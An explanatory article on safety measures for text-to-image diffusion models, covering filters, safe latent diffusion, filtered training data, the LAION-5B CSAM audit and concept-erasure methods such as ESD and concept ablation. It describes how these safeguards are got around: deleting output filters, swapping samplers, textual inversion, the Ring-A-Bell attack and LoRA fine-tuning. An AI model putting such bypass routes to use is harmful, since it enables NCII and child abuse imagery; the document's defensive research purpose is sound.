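# Removing unsafe capabilities from text-to-image models after training

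## How text-to-image models work and where safety tuning acts

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train such models on billions of captioned images from the web, which also contains pornography, gore and abuse. Much of the research on making these models safe uses Stable Diffusion, which was released in 2022 for anyone to download. Its developers trained it on more than 2.32 billion English image-text pairs from the public dataset LAION-5B. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that the developers kept images the dataset's creators had flagged as inappropriate. The model produced explicit pictures even when the prompt didn't ask for them. Given only a nationality and the word "body", it produced nudes 35% of the time on average across 50 countries, and more than 75% of the time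 for Japan.

An unsafe capability is a model's ability to produce a prohibited kind of image, even if ordinary prompts don't bring it out. Prohibited content ranges from nudity, which many services ban, to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual pictures of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Cleaning the training data and retraining the model is often too expensive, as Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) note in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. So developers and researchers mostly try to repair the base model, which is the model after its first large training run (pretraining) and before any safety tuning.

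### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion and its relatives are diffusion models. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that later systems adapted. Take a training image and mix in random noise, a little at a time, over 1,000 steps, until only noise remains. One formula gives any stage along the way:

noisy image = a × image + b × noise, with a² + b² = 1

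The value of a is close to 1 at the first step and close to 0 at the last. Training consists of picking an image, a step and a fresh noise sample at random, forming the mixture, and having the network predict the noise in it. The training error is the squared difference between the predicted and true noise. This noise prediction is the network's entire output.

To make a new picture, a loop of code called the sampler runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise, subtracts a small part of the noise the network predicts, adds a little fresh noise, and passes the result to the network again. Ho and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times; Stable Diffusion typically needs around 50 rounds. Because the picture is built up through many small corrections, whatever the model can draw exists only as a tendency to predict noise in certain ways. An engineer therefore can't remove its ability to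 draw, say, a naked body by finding and deleting a stored image.

Running diffusion on full-size images takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, which pairs an encoder network that compresses an image into a small grid of numbers (the latent) with a decoder network that reconstructs the image. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid. Diffusion then runs on the latent, and the decoder converts the result to pixels in one pass. The network that predicts the noise is a U-Net, which reduces the latent to a lower resolution and then brings it back to its original resolution.

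The prompt enters through a separate network, the text encoder, which turns the words into a list of vectors. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 this is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The U-Net reads those vectors in its cross-attention layers, which compute

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here Q (the queries) comes from the partly generated image, K and V (the keys and values) come from the text, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. For each spot in the image, the layer compares that spot's query with the key of every word. The softmax turns these comparisons into weights that add up to one, and the spot receives the weighted average of the words' values. With "a red car on a beach", the region turning into a car can draw mainly on "red" and "car". Two learned matrices produce K and V from the text, so editing these matrices is a natural way to cut the link between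 a word and what it looks like. Several erasure methods edit only the cross-attention layers.

### Classifier-free guidance

Cross-attention lets the prompt influence the noise prediction, and samplers then amplify that influence. The standard way to do it comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they hid the condition (for a text-to-image model, the caption) at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with it and without it. At each sampling step the network runs both ways, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

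guided prediction = ε(no prompt) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

The symbol ε stands for a noise prediction and s for the guidance scale, which users set between 0 and 20. A common value for Stable Diffusion is 7.5.

Suppose that, for one of the thousands of numbers in a prediction, the network gives 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. A guidance scale of 7.5 multiplies the difference of 0.10 to get 0.75. Adding that to 0.20 gives a guided prediction of 0.95, more than three times the prediction with the prompt. A scale of 1 would give 0.30, and a scale of 0 would ignore the prompt and give 0.20. Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight w equal to s − 1, where s is the scale used here, so papers that report "guidance 7.5" and "guidance 6.5" may mean the same thing. Stronger guidance makes individual images better but the set of images less varied.

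The same arithmetic can push an image away from something. If a user types a negative prompt, the sampler uses the prediction for that text in place of the prediction for no prompt. Say the prediction for "nudity" at our spot is 0.35. The result is 0.35 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.35), or −0.025, so the step leads away from nudity. Schramowski and colleagues built their safeguard, safe latent diffusion, on a refined version of this idea. They acknowledge that it works only because the model has learned what inappropriate images look like, and that anyone who reverses the direction of the guidance gets a generator of mostly inappropriate images.

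Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX keep this general plan but change the network and the path between image and noise. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) connects image and noise by a straight line, (1 − t) × image + t × noise, with t running from 0 to 1. The network predicts the velocity along that line, which is noise minus image, and a straight path takes fewer steps to follow back. A transformer replaces the U-Net. It processes text and image pieces in one sequence, so information passes both ways between them, whereas cross-attention only feeds a fixed text representation into the image. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes FLUX.1 as starting with blocks that keep separate weights for text and image, followed by 38 blocks that share them. The downloadable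 FLUX.1 [dev] is also "guidance-distilled", which means it takes the guidance scale as an input and produces the guided prediction directly (*FlowAlign*, 2025). As a result, safety methods that edit the U-Net's cross-attention matrices have no exact counterpart to edit in FLUX, and a distilled model in ordinary use doesn't compute the separate no-prompt prediction that some safeguards replace.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

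Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data. Hobbyists use it to teach a model their dog's face, developers use it to add safety behaviour, and other people use it to remove that behaviour. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model and produces a new file as large as the original.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to fine-tune a model by training far fewer numbers. Low-rank adaptation freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers. With rank 4, B and A have 4,000 entries each, so training adjusts 8,000. Hu and colleagues worked on language models, and on GPT-3 the method reduced the file to be stored from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Image-model users adopted it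 to add characters and styles.

A LoRA can stay a separate file, or its owner can merge it into the weights by addition. Anyone who has the file can then subtract it to recover W₀ exactly. If a developer ships a safeguard as a separate LoRA, users can leave it out. The developer can prevent this by merging the safeguard and never publishing the original weights or the LoRA file. But other people can still train LoRAs that restore sexual content, and these small files are as easy to share as ones that add a cartoon character.

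### Where a safeguard can sit

A hosted service may first run a prompt filter that rejects requests such as one for a nude photograph of a named actress. These filters are limited because a prompt's wording is a poor predictor of the image it will produce. Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts that real users had written for Stable Diffusion and that tended to produce unsafe images, and published them as the Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) benchmark. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, but 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion made from them counted as inappropriate.

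If the request gets through, the next safeguard is the model itself. A model whose developers removed nude pictures from its training data has little basis for generating one. Black Forest Labs filters several categories of nude and pornographic images out of its pretraining data. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) adds that a model can combine lawful features into an unlawful composite, so filtering out those features also protects against such composites.

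Developers can also change a model's weights after pretraining so that it no longer draws a chosen subject, style or kind of content, which is called concept erasure. Bui and colleagues write the common principle as a training error with two parts. The first is the gap between the edited model's noise prediction for the unwanted concept and the original model's prediction for a harmless replacement, called the anchor concept. The second penalizes changes to the predictions for a neutral concept. After such an edit, a prompt for a nude actress might produce a clothed one. Other methods leave the U-Net unchanged and edit the text encoder, as in Fuchi and Takagi's *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024).

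During generation, the sampler can steer the image away from nudity using the guidance arithmetic above. An output filter, usually an image classifier, can then withhold the finished image. Stable Diffusion came with such a filter, but when Schramowski and colleagues went to the public site lexica.art and tried prompts they knew would trigger it, the images appeared anyway, apparently without restriction.

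On a hosted service all five safeguards can work together, because the company runs the code. A download changes that:

| Safeguard | Is it in the weights? | What the holder must do to be rid of it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Yes | Teach the model the missing content |
| Changed weights | Yes | Fine-tune again, or swap in an unedited part |
| Prompt filter | No | Not run it |
| Steering during sampling | No | Use an ordinary sampler |
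| Output filter | No | Not run it |

Fuchi and Takagi edit the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. That encoder is a public CLIP model, so anyone with the files can undo the edit by putting the original back. Black Forest Labs supplies filters with its FLUX.2 models, and the licences for the most capable models require their use, but the software runs without them.

### Prompt-only access and weight access

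Someone requesting the nude actress may have prompt-only access or weight access. With prompt-only access, they send text, and often images, to a company's service and receive the output. The company can log the attempts, ban the account, or repair a weakness overnight. With weight access, they hold the model's files, and their attempts aren't logged. They can search for inputs using the model's internal calculations, start the sampler from a half-finished image, add a LoRA, or retrain the whole network. Open weights are model files that anyone can download, run and modify, so releasing them permanently gives everyone weight access. Black Forest Labs concedes that nobody can fully withdraw the copies if a vulnerability is found after release, and acknowledges that its published safety evaluation did not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning and LoRAs.

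How deep a safeguard has to go depends on whom the developer wants to stop. Suppression makes a concept hard to reach, while removal leaves the model unable to draw it without relearning it. The two can look identical in the model's outputs. If a model edited to erase dogs draws a landscape when given the prompt "dog", it may have lost the concept or only the connection between the word and the concept. Models also produce coherent images from random strings of letters, so a harmless image is weak evidence that the concept is gone.

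Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* They used seven methods to erase ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then used classifiers to check whether the concepts still appeared in the images. With one method, Unified Concept Editing, which rewrites the cross-attention weights by a formula, the concept appeared in 4.4% of images under ordinary prompts. Then, without changing the weights, the researchers searched for an artificial "word" that would make the model produce the concept, a technique called textual inversion. The concept now appeared in 71.2% of images, so most of what the method was supposed to have erased was still in the model.

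Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict noise badly for the target concept, stayed at 0.6% in both tests. It also did far more damage to unrelated concepts, which classifiers recognised in only 52.2% of its images, against 75.0% for Unified Concept Editing. Even then, "removed" would be too strong a word, because a probe that only added extra noise at each sampling step recovered the target concept 2.7% of the time on average, including in cases where the optimised attacks had failed. A failed attack therefore does not prove that a concept has been removed.

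Suppression may well be good enough for a hosted service, provided that users cannot reach the suppressed capability through prompts and images. It is a much weaker protection for models with open weights.

### What the usual measures can show

Attack success rate (ASR) is the number of attempts that yield a prohibited image, divided by the total number of attempts. It is the most direct measure, but also the easiest to misread. The rate depends on which classifier or person judges the images and on what counts as an attempt. Some tests count each image separately, while others count a prompt as successful if any of several images is prohibited. A low rate per image can also offer little protection against a user who keeps trying. At 1% per attempt, a hundred independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. The rate also covers only the attacks that the testers tried.

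Erasure papers often run the I2P prompts through a model and count how many images the automatic detector NudeNet flags as nude. This gives an easy, repeatable comparison on prompts that real people wrote, but those people were not trying to defeat an erasure method, so a good score does not show that a model can resist determined attackers. The counts also depend on which body parts a paper includes; Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. With their safeguard at its strongest, NudeNet and a second, broader classifier still counted 9% of I2P images as inappropriate, but they put the false-alarm rate at about the same level. More basically, a nudity detector cannot identify NCII or CSAM, because that depends on whether the person pictured is real and identifiable, or how old they are. Black Forest Labs used human labellers to assess this in its own tests.

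The other two standard measures concern what happens to the rest of the model. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A recognition network turns every image into a list of features, and the measure takes the mean μ and covariance Σ of each set:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better, and zero means that the two sets of images match in these statistics. The score depends heavily on which real images are used. Ho and colleagues' model scored 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images, so FIDs from different papers are rarely comparable. FID also doesn't reliably match people's preferences. Safe latent diffusion at full strength raised Stable Diffusion's FID from 14.43 to 18.76, but users judged its images as good as the originals or better in about 64% of comparisons.

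CLIPScore measures how well an image fits a text. CLIP converts both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, sometimes multiplied by a constant. A stable score on unrelated prompts suggests that the model still follows instructions. Some papers also report CLIPScore for the erased concept, where a lower score supposedly means better erasure, but this can be very misleading. Fuchi and Takagi erased the Eiffel Tower with four methods. The tower was missing from all their sample images, but the scores ranged from 0.111 to 0.213, against 0.256 for the original model. The method with the lowest score produced images unrelated to the prompt, while one that drew Paris without the tower scored 0.213. A method can therefore get a low score by ignoring the rest of the prompt. In Lu and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent got a higher (supposedly worse) CLIP score on the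 erased concept than Unified Concept Editing, although classifiers found the concept in far fewer of the images from gradient ascent.

FID and average CLIPScore over general prompts are unlikely to reveal damage to concepts similar to the erased one. Bui and colleagues tested for this damage by generating 500 images for each of 25 concepts and counting how often a classifier recognised the concept. When they erased the English springer, a breed of spaniel, by redirecting it to an empty prompt, the model also became markedly worse at generating the other dog breeds in the set, while fire engines and saxophones were largely unaffected.

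## 2022 to 2023: removable filters and retraining on filtered data

Stable Diffusion's developers could have left most pornography out of the training data, because the dataset they used, LAION-5B, came with labels for it. LAION, a non-profit organisation, built the dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. LAION's software searched the pages for images with alt-text, the description that screen readers read aloud to blind users, and used this text as the caption. It dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. It then used CLIP to score how well each caption matched its image, and dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. This last step removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion, as Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues report in *LAION-5B* (2022). LAION published only the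 links and captions, so anyone training on the dataset has to download the images from the websites that host them.

These checks tested whether a caption fitted its picture, so a pornographic photograph with an accurate caption would pass. LAION used CLIP to try to filter out illegal material. For other material, it trained a classifier to estimate the probability that each image was sexual, a score called p_unsafe. Beaumont's release announcement, *LAION-5B* (2022), reports that the classifier was 96% accurate on 3,000 hand-labelled images. About 2.9% of the English images, or about 67 million, scored above 0.5. LAION left them in, with their scores, so that researchers could study them and users could decide for themselves. It called the dataset "uncurated" and recommended it for research only.

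### The audit of LAION-5B

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, published an audit of the dataset, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel (2023) relied mainly on hashes, short fingerprints computed from image files. Child-protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images, so a researcher can look for matches without seeing the pictures. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies of a file, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can also find resized or compressed copies. Thiel also used classifiers and searches for images similar to one another, which can find material that isn't on any list. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view abuse images,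 and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.

404 Media reported that the audit found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and that outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. The validated images amount to about one in every 5.8 million entries in the dataset. The researchers thought the true number was probably far higher, because they had examined only a small part of the dataset, and only since that September.

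The Stanford group thought these images probably influenced the models' ability to produce harmful pictures, according to Fortune (2023). That is plausible, but counting links to them can't establish it. Someone would have to train a second model without the images and compare the two.

LAION took the dataset down on the day it learned the report's full findings, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It had compared its links and stored image hashes with more than 16 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds abuse images online, and with others from Thiel. It then removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the audit. LAION (2024) calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, and says the figure refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands. But it is an upper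 bound only for images these organisations already knew about, because new abuse images aren't on the lists and the hashes LAION used miss altered copies of old ones. LAION concluded that the best available classifiers were not reliable enough on their own, and advised other dataset builders to use hash lists too.

The cleaned dataset comes in two versions. The stricter one drops about 176 million image-caption pairs whose images have a p_unsafe score above 0.45. The other drops only the roughly 65 million pairs that score above 0.95 and also have suspicious words in their captions.

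None of this changes a model that has already been trained. Thiel's report recommended that companies stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. By September 2024 the AI company Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the hosting site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

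### The output filter

Stable Diffusion's first safeguard was an output filter, which its developers added three days before the public release on 22 August 2022. They didn't document how it worked. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked it out from the code.

The filter compares the CLIP vector of each finished image with 17 stored vectors, each representing an unwanted concept. If the similarity to any of them exceeds that concept's threshold, the program replaces the image with a black one. Three further vectors represent "special care" concepts. If an image is close to one of these, the filter lowers the thresholds for the 17 unwanted concepts.

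The developers had published the vectors but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues ran long lists of likely words through CLIP and looked for vectors that matched the published ones. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 were sexual, and the three special care concepts described children. The filter did not check for violence or gore, so it let through violent pictures, including those of children.

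The filter was unreliable on nudity too. CLIP's vector summarises the whole image, so unrelated details make it less similar to the stored concept. When the researchers asked for a billboard of a naked man above a street, about half of the explicit images got past the filter. It also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt named Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz instead.

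A better classifier would fix some of this, and a hosted service could use one effectively. But it would not stop people who run the model themselves, since they can delete the filter from the code. According to one tutorial from August 2022, this takes five seconds.

### Safe latent diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues tried to prevent the unsafe image from forming in the first place. Their method, safe latent diffusion, needs no training and no classifier. It uses a fixed text that lists unwanted content, such as "violence", "nudity" and "cruelty", and has the model make a third noise prediction for that text at every step. The sampler then computes

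guided prediction = ε(no prompt) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt) − γ]

γ = μ × [ε(unsafe text) − ε(no prompt)]

Without γ, this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. The factor μ sets how strongly to correct each of the thousands of numbers in the prediction. For each number, the sampler subtracts the prediction for the unsafe text from the prediction for the prompt. If the result is below a threshold λ, the sampler corrects the number, and μ grows with the size of the difference up to a maximum of 1. Otherwise, μ is 0 and the number is unchanged.

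In the earlier example, the predictions were 0.20 for no prompt, 0.30 for the prompt and 0.35 for the unsafe text. At the method's medium setting, λ is 0.01. The prompt's prediction minus the unsafe text's is −0.05, which is below λ, and the scaling brings μ to its maximum of 1. So γ is 0.15, and the guided prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.15), or −0.175, instead of the usual 0.95. If the prediction for the unsafe text were only 0.22, the difference would be 0.08, μ would be 0, and the guided prediction would stay at 0.95. An ordinary negative prompt would change it to 0.82. This selectivity is the method's main advantage over negative prompts, which tend to change the whole picture.

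Two more adjustments help to preserve the image. At all but the strongest setting, the correction starts only after 7 to 15 of the roughly 50 steps, when the composition has begun to form. The sampler also carries over part of its earlier corrections, so the correction grows stronger where its direction has stayed the same. At the medium setting, a nude figure might come out wearing a bikini, and at the stronger settings, something closer to a dress.

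Schramowski and colleagues built the I2P benchmark to test the method. They chose 26 keywords covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each keyword, they searched lexica.art, a site that stores Stable Diffusion images with their prompts, and took the prompts behind the 250 closest images. The search compared keywords with images rather than prompts, which is why many of the prompts look innocent. Because these prompts had already produced such images in early versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that processes text differently may score better on I2P without being safer.

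They generated ten images per prompt. The share their classifiers counted as inappropriate fell from 39% to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the four settings, from weakest to strongest. A plain negative prompt with the same list of words reduced it to 18%. They describe negative prompts as less effective than safe latent diffusion, but only its two strongest settings did better. Safe latent diffusion also reduced the bias in the "body" prompts for 50 countries. At the strong setting, nudes fell from 35% of images to about 9% on average, and from over 75% to 12% for Japan.

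But safe latent diffusion, like the output filter, leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model can avoid it by using an ordinary sampler.

### Stable Diffusion 2 and filtered training data

Rando and colleagues argued that removing sensitive images from the training set would probably prevent misuse much better than any output filter. Schramowski and colleagues disagreed with removing all such images because their method needs a model that has learned what unsafe content looks like.

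For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI used LAION's scores to leave out images that were likely to be sexual and trained a new model on the rest. It filtered the diffusion network's training images but not the text encoder's training data. The scores also couldn't identify every sexual image. If the classifier missed 4% of them, nearly three million would remain among the 2.3 billion English image-text pairs.

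Users complained that Stable Diffusion 2.0 was worse. It's not clear how much of the lost quality came from filtering, since that version also had a different text encoder. Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1, which came out a few weeks later. According to the Stanford audit, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular model for making explicit images at the end of 2023, because people were dissatisfied with its more heavily filtered successors.

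When Schramowski and colleagues repeated their "body" test on version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, it still produced nudes more often than version 1.4 did with safe latent diffusion. Combining filtering with safe latent diffusion worked better than either alone.

Version 2.1 also compares poorly with models that researchers edited after training. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated one image for each I2P prompt and used NudeNet to count the exposed body parts. Their total includes feet, bellies, armpits and male chests, which few people would call unsafe, so the last column below excludes them. ESD is an early erasure method that fine-tunes the model. RECE, Gong and colleagues' own method, repeats Unified Concept Editing on whatever still brings the concept back.

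| Model | All body parts counted | Female breasts, genitals and buttocks only |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 258 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (filtered data) | 485 | 151 |
| 1.4 with safe latent diffusion, medium | 354 | 98 |
| 1.4 edited with Unified Concept Editing | 186 | 56 |
| 1.4 edited with ESD | 121 | 25 |
| 1.4 edited with RECE | 66 | 12 |

On the narrower count, version 2.1 produced 41% less nudity than version 1.4, and RECE produced 95% less. Gong and colleagues also tried Ring-A-Bell, an attack that writes prompts to bring out an erased concept without access to the model. It succeeded on 83% of 143 prompts against version 1.4 and on 73% against version 2.1. The rates for the edited models were 70% with ESD, 33% with Unified Concept Editing and 13% with RECE.

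These numbers are bad for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but they are much weaker evidence about filtering in general, because the filter was loose and version 2.1 differs from version 1.4 in more than its data. A fair comparison would train one model on filtered data and an otherwise identical one on unfiltered data, erase the unwanted concept from the second, and attack both. There is little work of this kind on image models, even from 2025 and 2026. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It trained matching models with and without filtering, but did not compare filtering with erasure.

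### Why filtering out the prohibited images isn't enough

Image models can combine things they have only seen separately. A model that has learned what astronauts and horses look like can draw an astronaut on a horse. Similarly, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce CSAM even if its training data contained none. Removing every abuse image from LAION-5B would therefore not have been enough to rule this out.

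To prevent the combination, a developer has to remove at least one of the two parts. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that works on responsible technology, therefore advise developers to keep images of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Black Forest Labs' filtering targets the other part, pornography.

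Creţu and colleagues tested removing images of children from training data. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting a child from an image, its caption or both. The best found 93.9% of the children in a sample of web images, but wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children. At that detection rate, a filter would miss millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions.

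They then trained Stable Diffusion's architecture from scratch on datasets of 2.3 million and 34 million images, with and without filtering. Because they couldn't legally or ethically test for CSAM, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the images. For each model, they estimated how many attempts a user would need for a 95% chance of success. With filtering, a user needed at most 12, which means that more than one attempt in five succeeded, although the children looked about seven years older than those from the unfiltered models. As side effects of the filtering, prompts for "mother" produced older women, and the model trained on the larger dataset became worse at drawing playgrounds.

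Glasses are a much simpler addition than sexual content, so using them as a stand-in may make the combination look easier than it is. These models were also trained at a far smaller scale than commercial ones, but a larger dataset would leave more images of children after filtering, and a larger model would be better at combining what it had learned. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters for children give limited protection to a hosted model.

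With open weights, even this limited protection disappeared. After brief fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones.

Better detection wouldn't solve this. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues chose Sprigatito, a Pokémon that appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained and so could not have been in its training data. Neither its name nor 20 different descriptions produced it. After they fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 generated images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses, a combination the model had to put together itself.

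Something similar had already happened in 2022 with GLIDE, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI had removed images of people from the training data of the version it released, and its researchers could not get that model to draw a person. According to Beaumont's announcement, the model could draw people after a developer named Clay Mullis fine-tuned it on part of LAION's data.

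## 2023: the first methods that edit a trained model's weights

Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took about 150,000 GPU-hours, and the new model still drew naked people. In March 2023, two research teams proposed editing the existing model instead, and one of their methods took about five minutes per concept. Because the edit is in the weights, everyone who downloads the edited model gets it, and there is no separate filter to delete.

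The teams disagreed about whether someone with access to a model's weights could get around an edit. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues wrote that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues warned that such a user could restore the concept. Gandikota and colleagues had tested their edited models only by prompting them. In August 2023, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* reported recovering erased concepts without changing the weights.

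### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota and colleagues called their method Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It fine-tunes the model so that an image becomes less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the unwanted concept:

new P(image) ∝ P(image) / P(concept | image)^η

The exponent η (eta) sets the strength of the edit. Suppose η is 1 and, according to the original model, image A is ten times as likely as image B to show "nudity". The edit then cuts the probability of generating A, relative to B, to a tenth of what it was.

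A diffusion model doesn't output these probabilities, but training needs only their gradients, which show how to change an image to make it more probable. Bayes' rule turns P(concept | image) into P(image | concept) × P(concept) / P(image). After taking logarithms and gradients, P(concept) drops out because it doesn't depend on the image:

∇log new P(image) = ∇log P(image) − η × [∇log P(image | concept) − ∇log P(image)]

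At any given noise level, the model's noise prediction is proportional to this kind of gradient and points the opposite way. Replacing each gradient with the matching prediction gives the training target:

target = ε(no prompt) − η × [ε(concept) − ε(no prompt)]

This is classifier-free guidance with the direction reversed. In the earlier example, one number in the prediction was 0.20 without a prompt and 0.35 with the prompt "nudity". The target for that number is 0.20 − η(0.35 − 0.20), which is 0.05 when η is 1 and −0.25 when η is 3.

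The sampler amplifies the change. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction for the prompt "nudity" is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.15, or 1.325. If the edit leaves the no-prompt prediction at 0.20, the edited model's is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.05 − 0.20), or −0.925. An ordinary sampler therefore steers away from nudity when a user asks for it, much as it would with a negative prompt.

Training requires only the name of the concept, not any images. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model. In each of 1,000 updates, the model under training partly generates an image from the prompt "nudity". The frozen copy predicts the noise in that partial image with and without the prompt, and the update moves the trained model's prediction towards the target calculated from those two predictions.

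The method has two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the words of the prompt enter, and ESD-u changes the rest of the U-Net. The layers ESD-u changes help draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car", so changing them affects a concept even when the prompt doesn't name it. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, other artists' styles also lost some of their features, while ESD-x mostly affected prompts that named Van Gogh. They preferred ESD-u for erasing nudity because many I2P prompts produce nudes without mentioning nudity.

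"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" tested ESD-x on the styles of five modern artists that users had reported Stable Diffusion imitating. Thirteen participants looked at five real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another picture was by the same artist. Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21, slightly above real works by similar artists (3.16). After erasure with ESD-x, the score fell to 1.12, compared with 2.00 for safe latent diffusion and 2.22 for a negative prompt.

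For nudity, ESD-u at η = 1 reduced NudeNet's count on the I2P prompts from 796 to 134, a fall of 83%. Stable Diffusion 2.0, with all its retraining, scored 417. Stronger settings removed more nudity but did more damage elsewhere:

| η | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on ten kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Whole object categories were harder to erase cleanly. Averaged over ten classes, ESD-u cut the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object from 78.2% to 12.6%. Recognition of the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. When the erased class was churches, the classifier still recognised one in 54.2% of images, because the edit often removed the crosses but left the building.

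Gandikota and colleagues also tried erasing the Eiffel Tower using paraphrases such as "a famous landmark of Paris". Before the edits, the tower appeared in 79 of 100 images from prompts that named it. Afterward, it appeared in 38 on average. They concluded that ESD responds to meaning and not just to particular words, which seems right, although almost half of the towers remained.

### Concept ablation

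ESD's target specifies what to avoid, but not what to draw instead. *All but One* (2023) criticises this, noting that ESD tends to turn the erased concept into something completely unrelated. In concept ablation, Kumari and colleagues' method, the developer chooses the replacement, called the anchor concept. Someone who wants to erase Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes, might choose "cat" as the anchor.

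To prepare the training data, Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, and the original model made 1,000 images from them. They then changed "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt. Training adds noise to a cat image and reduces the difference between two predictions:

training error = ‖ε(cat prompt) − ε(Grumpy Cat prompt)‖

The method holds the cat prediction fixed during each update, so only the Grumpy Cat prediction changes. Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", the edit could still distort images of ordinary cats, so a second loss term keeps training the model on ordinary cat images with their original prompts.

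To remove nudity, the same approach might use "a clothed person" as the anchor. If the prediction for that prompt is 0.22, training moves the prediction for "nudity" from 0.35 towards 0.22. Once it reaches 0.22, the guided prediction at a guidance scale of 7.5 is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.02, or 0.35, the same as the sampler would compute for "a clothed person". ESD gave a guided prediction of −0.925, which doesn't correspond to any particular picture.

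Concept ablation worked well on narrow targets. Kumari and colleagues tested it on eight prompts that made Stable Diffusion reproduce images from its training data. On average, ablation reduced near-copies from 60.1% of the outputs to 0.3%. The choice of weights also mattered. When they trained only the text encoder's word embeddings, a small spelling mistake in the prompt could make the model draw the erased character again. Editing the cross-attention layers prevented this.

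A concept can have many names. After researchers erased Van Gogh from a model, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his *Starry Night*. They could fix this by erasing the title too, but only because they had thought to test that prompt.

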